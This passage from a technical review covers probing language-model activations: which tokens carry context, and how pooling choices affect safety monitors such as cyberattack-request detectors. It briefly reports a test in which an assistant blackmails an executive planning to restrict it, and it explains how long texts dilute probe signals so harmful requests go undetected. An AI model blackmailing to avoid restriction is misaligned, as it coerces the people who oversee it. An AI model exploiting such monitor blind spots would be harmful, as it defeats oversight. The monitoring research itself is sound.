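| Irrelevant tokens after the preference | Effect of the full stop relative to the phrase before it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

Tigges and colleagues also used real film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at commas reduced accuracy by 18 points, so they attribute nearly half of the effect to the commas. Their other measure, the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, fell by 71% when the direction was removed everywhere and by 18% when it was removed only at commas, which puts the commas' share at about a quarter. Either share is large for a few punctuation marks. Removing the direction from an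 equal number of ordinary words would show whether commas matter more than other tokens.

Each of these commas summarises a single phrase, but a box's contents depend on several phrases. Bogdan and Lindsey also found only partial records at full stops, as did Oh and Demberg. A decoder can apparently summarise a sentence at its end without updating a complete record there.

### Punctuation in three other models

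In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested how much information about a reasoning problem punctuation tokens can carry. They trained GPT-2, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer questions such as "Is Harry round?" from a few facts and rules. Then, one layer at a time, they zeroed either the vectors at full stops and question marks or all the other vectors.

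Punctuation is necessary at a layer if accuracy collapses without it, and sufficient if accuracy holds up with punctuation alone. It was both in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's, although it was sufficient in three of Gemma's layers.

The GPT-2 result is harder to interpret because the question mark ends the prompt, and a decoder produces its answer from the last token. Any symbol in that position would probably be necessary and sufficient in the upper layers. Setting vectors to zero is also a crude intervention, and the arithmetic experiments showed that crude replacements can destroy an ability that gentler ones leave intact.

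Chauhan and colleagues tested what the first full stop in a prompt carries. They took the vector at the full stop after a sentence like "Ben is purple", put it in place of the one after "Dave is nice", and asked the model whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that followed the transplanted sentence rose from a little over 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then fell back at later layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had little effect on Gemma. At least two of the models therefore seem to pass a sentence's content through its full stop, within a narrow range of layers. The three models differ in size, design and training, so the comparison can't explain why Gemma differs.

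### Do function words absorb context?

Function words, such as "the", "of" and "he", might collect context for a similar reason, since they mean little on their own. Cho, Yang and colleagues tested this idea in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), using 800 words and ten models, both encoders and decoders. They first measured how much each word alone changed a model's answers to 150 questions. Then they put each word into the same 128 sentence templates and compared its vectors across the templates.

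Words with less information of their own had vectors that varied more from sentence to sentence. Words also absorbed context selectively. "Newton" tended to change the representation of a following "he" more than that of "she", and nouns that refer to people had more effect on "who" than on "which".

However, variation alone doesn't show what a vector contains. In a decoder, the vector at "the" also helps predict the next word, and that prediction differs from sentence to sentence. The vector could therefore vary a great deal without storing anything for later use.

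Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this alternative in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*. They measured how many independent ways the vectors of each word class can vary, and how much each word's nearest neighbours change between layers. The vectors of function words generally expanded into more dimensions, and then contracted, earlier than those of content words. In two encoders, the nearest neighbours of function words stayed relatively similar to those at the first layer, but in two decoders, function words moved furthest from their original neighbours.

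Vallisa and colleagues suggest that a decoder can relate a function word to the noun it governs only after processing that noun. But when the noun comes later, as with "the", the decoder's vector at the function word can't draw on it at any layer. The changes in that vector must come from earlier text, perhaps as the model narrows down which noun to expect. If so, a probe's success at "the" would have more to do with prediction than with storage.

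In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether later predictions depend on function words in particular. They replaced all the articles, prepositions or punctuation marks within a given distance of a target word, and compared the damage with that from replacing the same number of random content words. The table gives the number of distances at which replacing the function words did more damage.

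| Replaced | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 7 of 20 | 8 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Prepositions | 7 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Punctuation | 0 of 20 | 1 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Only the prepositions in OPT stand out. The estimates varied up to twofold between runs, and deleting a word from the text isn't the same as removing the contextual information in its vector. Still, these results don't support a general rule that later predictions depend on articles or punctuation more than on other words.

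In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya inserted extra commas at likely clause boundaries. When the target was 80 tokens away, the commas harmed GPT-2's predictions about a quarter as much as inserted random content words did. But random words disrupt a sentence in ways that a well-placed comma does not, and they were inserted at random positions, so the comparison confounds token type with position. In Llama-3.2-3B, the commas did move the target word up the model's ranking.

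Finally, Dangal and Shakya increased the attention that models pay to function words. At short range, attention rose by 16% to 24%, but GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B did no better. Gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT, and two runs of Llama-3.2-3B suggested slight harm. Dangal and Shakya infer that a function word matters because of what the model has computed in its vector, not because of how much attention it receives. They didn't verify that attention also rose at longer distances, which weakens that conclusion a little.

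### Little content, or the place of the answer?

Two things could explain why the boxes probes do best at "the", where they find 63% of the objects in the queried box. The word has little content of its own, which might leave more of its vector free for context. It also comes last, at the point where the model has to name an object.

Adding words after "the" can't separate these, because a decoder's vector at "the" doesn't depend on later words. Instead, the text before "the" has to change what the model predicts next. Solved examples at the start of the prompt can do this, and objects such as rice or sugar help because they sound natural with or without an article. The query ends in either "Box 1 contains the" or "Box 1 now contains", so the last word is always two words after the box number.

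| Last word | Examples that make an object come next | Examples that make another word come next |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | Box 2 contains the rice. | Box 2 contains the following: rice. |
| "contains" | Box 2 now contains rice. | Box 2 now contains the rice. |

Researchers would use the same stories in all four conditions, train separate probes for each, and check that the model predicts the intended kind of word. They should probe every layer, since the last one almost inevitably favours the middle column. "Some" and "holds" could serve as a second pair of words, so that the result doesn't depend on a quirk of "the" or "contains".

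If low content matters, both scores in the top row should be higher than those below them. If the place of the answer matters, both scores in the middle column should be higher than those to their right. Suppose the F1 scores were 0.60 and 0.25 for "the", and 0.55 and 0.20 for "contains". The type of word would make a difference of 0.05 and the place of the answer a difference of 0.35, so most of the advantage of "the" would come from standing last.

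A similar design would work for punctuation. Each operation phrase could be followed by a comma, a function word such as "then", or a content word such as "today", always at the same distance from the box number and before the same sentence. Probes would show what information each token holds, and swapping the tokens' vectors between stories would show whether the model uses it. If "today" does as well as the comma on both tests, then what matters is being at the end of the phrase, not being punctuation.

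## Choosing reading positions in conversations and for monitoring

In the boxes task, researchers know from the query which fact to look for and where the model has to use it. Most conversations have no such query, so a developer who wants to catch a request for help with a cyberattack, or to follow the mood of an exchange, has to choose reading positions some other way. The best choice depends on whether the developer wants to detect something or to find out where the model computed it.

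### Emotion at the end of a message and at the start of the reply

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published their study of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. They averaged the residual stream over all tokens of a story from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion is then, for example,

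v(calm) = average over the "calm" stories − average over all emotions

They removed from each emotion vector the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral transcripts, because unrelated features of a text could otherwise affect the scores. They then scored each token by how strongly its activation pointed along each vector, mostly at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They don't take these vectors as evidence that the model feels anything.

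The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the reply's. In one, the user has lost a job after fifteen years. In another, AI makes the user nervous. They compared the scores at the full stop near the end of the message with those at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The correlation was only 0.11. The score for "loving" rose at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user had expressed.

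The researchers then let the model write 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the emotion scores over them. Scores at the colon correlated with these averages at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for scores at the full stop. The colon's higher correlation is unsurprising, since the model predicts the first word of the reply from that position. Part of the 0.87 may reflect what Claude's replies have in common. If "loving" is high at every colon and in most replies, it raises a correlation taken across emotions without helping to predict any particular reply. Comparing each colon with the replies to the other seven messages would show how large this effect is.

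Reading activations at the colon can also give a warning before the model has written anything. In a test of an earlier version of the model, an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is about to restrict it and that he is having an affair. The test used six versions of the prompt, each run fifty times, and the "desperate" reading at the colon tended to be higher for the versions that led to more blackmail. Six prompts is a small sample, but adding the "desperate" vector to the activations throughout the test raised the blackmail rate and subtracting it lowered it, so the direction affects behaviour.

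### Emotions that return when a person is mentioned

The layer matters as well as the token. In one pair of messages, a marriage has lately been "really hard" in one and "really good" in the other, and both then describe the same anniversary party. In the early layers, the "happy" scores differed most at the word "hard" or "good" and hardly at all during the description of the party. In the late layers, some of the difference persisted through the description and grew large at the colon. Probing only an early layer would have suggested that the model had dropped the context.

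Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions, followed by a sentence that refers to both people again. At a word that refers to one of them, such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion scored low in the early layers and higher in later ones. The score for the other person's emotion stayed low.

This looks like retrieval on demand, but nobody has asked how either person feels. Mentioning the person is enough to trigger the retrieval. In the boxes task, the ending "Box 1 faces the" would test whether mentioning a box is also enough.

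### The search for a persistent emotional state

The emotion vectors follow what is relevant at a given point in the text, so the researchers looked for a direction that would reflect a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the conversation is about something else. They generated five kinds of dialogue, each with a preamble describing a character's emotional state. They then trained one linear probe on activations from that character's turns to choose among 15 emotions. They held out 10% of the data for testing, with chance accuracy at 1/15, or 0.067.

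| What the character does | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| expresses the emotion naturally | 0.713 |
| hides the emotion | 0.760 |
| talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| writes a story | 0.760 |
| discusses other people | 0.826 |

When the researchers ran the probe over a large collection of natural documents, scores were very low overall, and the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion. They concluded that the probe may have overfitted to quirks of its training dialogues. The figures above therefore may not mean that the model carries a character's emotion through turns that never express it.

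The test set could not reveal such a problem because it came from the same five kinds of dialogue. Each preamble describes the emotion, so the model can copy it from there to later tokens. The model that wrote the dialogues was also given the emotion, which may have influenced its choice of words. Putting the same turns after different preambles would separate these explanations. If the probe's output changed with the preamble, the activations would be carrying the emotion forward; otherwise, the probe would be relying on the wording.

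Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a persistent state, if there is one, is either nonlinear or implicit in the keys and values that attention uses. On the second account, information about the emotion stays at the words that revealed it until a later token retrieves it through attention. The two-person scenarios fit this account well. One could test it directly by replacing the keys and values at the preamble with those from a dialogue about a different emotion, then asking the model how the character feels.

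The failure on natural text is strong evidence against this probe, because one of its training conditions contained openly expressed emotion, so it should at least have responded to emotional passages. The failure is much weaker evidence against a persistent state in general, since a probe trained on labelled natural conversations might find a direction that this one missed. It also doesn't show that the model loses information about how people feel, because the model can retrieve the emotion again when a person is mentioned.

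Another experiment is relevant to monitoring one participant. The researchers generated dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently, and computed separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and they were nearly orthogonal to the vectors for the other speaker's emotion. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names made little difference.

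A linear probe for "the user's emotion" would therefore need different weights in the user's turns and the assistant's turns. Othello probes had a similar problem with "black" and "white", and a similar solution is to label the emotion as the current speaker's or the other speaker's.

### Four ways to read a whole conversation

A strong signal may last only a few words. In one transcript, a user asked about a contract that wasn't attached. The "surprised" vector was barely active during the user's message and rose sharply only where the model's reasoning mentioned the missing file. A probe at the end of the message would have missed that rise. Monitors therefore often pool readings from many tokens.

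Suppose a linear probe gives each of n tokens a score sⱼ = w · xⱼ. The usual ways to get a single score for the text are:

- last token: sₙ
- mean: (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n
- maximum: the largest of s₁, …, sₙ
- attention: a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, where aⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) / (exp(q · x₁) + … + exp(q · xₙ))

In learned attention pooling, training adjusts q along with w, so the probe learns which tokens to weight most. These weights are separate from the model's own attention. Some studies pool the vectors first and score the result. This doesn't change the score for a linear probe with mean pooling, but it can with max pooling, because taking the largest value of each entry separately can produce a vector that doesn't occur at any token.

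Suppose a text counts as harmful if its score is above zero. Each ordinary token scores −1, and each of the five tokens in a harmful request in the middle of the text scores 4. The attention probe has learned to give each of those five tokens about 20 times the weight of an ordinary one (q · x = 3 instead of 0). The table also includes a compromise, the highest mean score in any window of ten neighbouring tokens.

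| Reading | Score, 100 tokens | Score, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 1.57 | −0.95 |
| Highest ten-token mean | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |

A probe that takes the mean over tokens fails to detect the request even in the short text. One that uses attention detects it there but not in the long text, where 9,995 ordinary tokens outweigh the request's five. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but is more prone to false alarms. If one ordinary token in 10,000 scores high by chance, a harmless text of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of containing such a token, and one of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance.

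Both problems appeared when Kramár and colleagues tested their probes for cyberattack requests on very long prompts, which they made by adding whole code repositories to short ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Except where noted in the table, the researchers trained the probes only on short prompts and conversations. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Pooling | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
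|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Sum of several maxima | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The "sum of several maxima" is a method called MultiMax, which learns several scores per token, takes each score's maximum across the tokens and adds these maxima up. A version with 20 scores caught every long attack but raised a false alarm on 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved most of the problem, but took 22 times the resources. The probes in the table differ in more than pooling, because all except the mean probe first pass each vector through a small neural network.

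### Which pooling worked best

On shorter texts, no method was best in every case. Most of these studies report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, such as toxicity and academic tone, mostly in passages of 300 to 500 tokens. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) used the prompt and written reasoning of seven models to predict whether the final reply would be harmful. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) trained probes for high-stakes conversations on one kind of conversation and tested them on another. *The Hidden States Cookbook* (Bogachov, Letov and Zhao, 2026) classified banking customers' requests, with or without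 added greetings and small talk. The table gives their results in that order, in percent.

| Task | Measure | Last token | Mean | Maximum | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 concepts in passages | AUROC | 76.4 | 77.0 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| Harmful reply, from the reasoning | AUROC | 72.0 | 91.3 | 92.5 | not tested |
| High-stakes conversation | AUROC | 69 | 77 | not tested | 76 |
| Banking request, clean | F1 | 90.8 | 88.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
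| Banking request, with small talk | F1 | 90.0 | 86.4 | 88.9 | 90.3 |

Much of the variation seems to depend on where the evidence is. Evidence of high stakes can appear anywhere in a conversation, so probes that read every token have an advantage. Bajwa and Poesio found the opposite for sycophancy. In their data, an assistant either repeats a user's false claim or corrects it, and the replies follow a template in which usually only the last content word differs. On new examples about arithmetic, a last-token probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.879. The mean probes did worst because they averaged the one informative word with the shared template. The last-token probe may owe some of its score to detecting agreement of any kind, since the researchers did not score sycophantic and honest agreement separately.

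*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses pairs of texts that differ only in their last token. In a causal decoder, the vectors at all earlier tokens are identical, so subtracting one text's average from the other's leaves exactly the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens. Across 5,030 items, the measured ratio of the last-token difference to the averaged difference matched the number of tokens to within 0.002 on average. Averaging adds no information for these pairs and makes the signal weaker in longer texts.

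In reasoning traces, the last token performed poorly partly because readings there are unstable. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that the probe's output, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. A running mean is smoother but responds less and less to new tokens, because after 1,000 tokens a new one has only a thousandth of the weight. They preferred a running maximum, taken separately for each entry of a transformed vector.

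The kind of training data mattered too. Probes trained on the models' own reasoning averaged about 85% with the last token and 96% with the maximum. For probes trained on replies placed in a fixed template, the last-token average fell to about 53%, close to guessing. A probe trained at the end of a template may not transfer to the end of a chain of reasoning.

Bogachov and colleagues recommend attention pooling for messages with small talk, where it scored 2.6 points higher than the model's default classifier on the banking data. But that classifier also reads the last token, and their own version of last-token pooling scored only 0.3 points below attention, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. They also fine-tuned the model, so it could learn to move the relevant information to the last token, which can't happen when a probe is trained on a fixed model.

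Agarwal's differences are small on average but larger for concepts of medium difficulty, where the best rule, a hierarchical window-based one, beat the last token by 4 to 11 points. The averages include several concepts with an AUROC of about 0.4, which is worse than guessing. For these concepts, each passage appeared twice, with and without the relevant words. If one version was in the training data and the other in the test data, a probe that had memorised the passage would label the test version wrongly. This would be another reason to keep related texts in the same set.

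Task difficulty may also affect which method works best. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) classifies text on environmental, social and governance topics. The last token worked best on the environmental task, and the maximum over tokens worked best on the other two. The paper suggests that the environmental task is easy enough for the last token to summarise the sentence, while the harder tasks depend on a few strong signals.

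### When attention pooling does worse

Attention pooling can do worse than the mean, even though it could in principle imitate it by giving every token the same weight. It has to learn its weights, and limited or unrepresentative training data can produce bad ones. Attention pooling failed on long prompts, but Kramár and colleagues found that it matched the best methods on public datasets where the training and test texts were alike.

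Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, compared attention pooling with averaging over tokens in a probe that predicts whether a model's output is unsafe. They described each token by its angular distances to 600 reference examples, so that a probe trained on one model could work on another. With these features, attention pooling did clearly worse than averaging. Giving the rarer class more weight in training helped a lot but didn't close the gap. On one of the two datasets, the gap was largest for long outputs. With ordinary activations, the two methods did about equally well. One possible reason attention pooling didn't do better is that 600 training prompts, few of them from the rarer class, were not enough to learn both what to look for and where.

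Attention pooling also did badly in a study of generated text. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene in an image caption and pooled the vectors of the 128 tokens it generated. They measured how well the similarities between captions matched those between the corresponding images in a vision model, where 1 is a perfect match. Mean pooling scored 0.411, max pooling 0.351, attention pooling 0.293 and the best single token 0.291. The attention weights were not trained for this task, so the result is weak evidence about learned pooling.

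Wang and colleagues also found that combining the first, middle and final thirds of the generated text worked better than using any third alone, which suggests that the thirds contain complementary information. Averaging over the prompt tokens did not produce a similar improvement. Early prompt tokens cannot contain information from later in the caption, so including them can dilute the information in later tokens. Whether to average may therefore depend on whether the tokens come from the prompt or the model's output.

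### Why good detection can hide the place of assembly

Like Liu's decoder for the bAbI stories, a pooled probe can combine facts that the model never brought together. In the boxes task, it could tally the operations. Suppose each phrase's vector encodes only its own operation, so that a probe for "apple in this box" scores +1 where the apple goes in, −1 where it comes out and 0 elsewhere. Over n phrases, the mean for Box 0 is (1 − 1)/n = 0 and the mean for Box 1 is 1/n. With stories of a fixed length, a threshold between the two would always give the right answer, even though the probe did the adding and no token held the apple's final location.

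The mean also ignores order, so it is the same whether the high scores come before or after a question. If the pooled tokens include the query phrase, the probe's success could come entirely from the token "the". In a conversation, averaging over both turns would mix the user's fear with the calm of the reply, while reading the probe at the full stop and the colon keeps them separate.

The maximum and the attention weights pick out particular tokens. In one sycophantic reply, the attention probe of Bajwa and Poesio put 0.38 of its weight on the answer word that echoed the user's claim. But these weights show which tokens best separated the training labels. Such a token may simply contain a revealing word whose meaning the model may have computed elsewhere.

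A procedure for choosing positions could therefore run as follows:

1. Decide when the result has to be available. A monitor that should block a harmful reply before it begins can use tokens only up to the colon. One that checks finished replies can use all of them.

2. For detection, leave out tokens that are the same in every text. In the high-stakes data of Bajwa and Poesio, formatting tokens made up 53% of a training example and diluted the signal until the researchers excluded them.

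3. Match the pooling to the likely evidence. The last token suits evidence that always comes at the end, and the mean suits evidence spread over the whole text. For a short passage in a long text, the highest window is a good first choice. Learned attention is worth trying if there is plenty of training data that resembles the texts in use.

4. Test the candidates on texts as long as the longest the monitor will meet, and report missed cases and false alarms separately for each length.

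5. To find where the model assembles something, don't pool, but compare single tokens as in the sweep for the boxes task. Good candidates are the end of the user's message, the colon and each new mention of a person, along with the tokens just before and just after whatever might trigger retrieval.

6. If both are wanted, use the pooled probe to find the relevant conversations, then run the single-token probes on those. A high-scoring window is a reasonable place to start, but the earlier tokens that it could draw on need checking too, ideally with an intervention.
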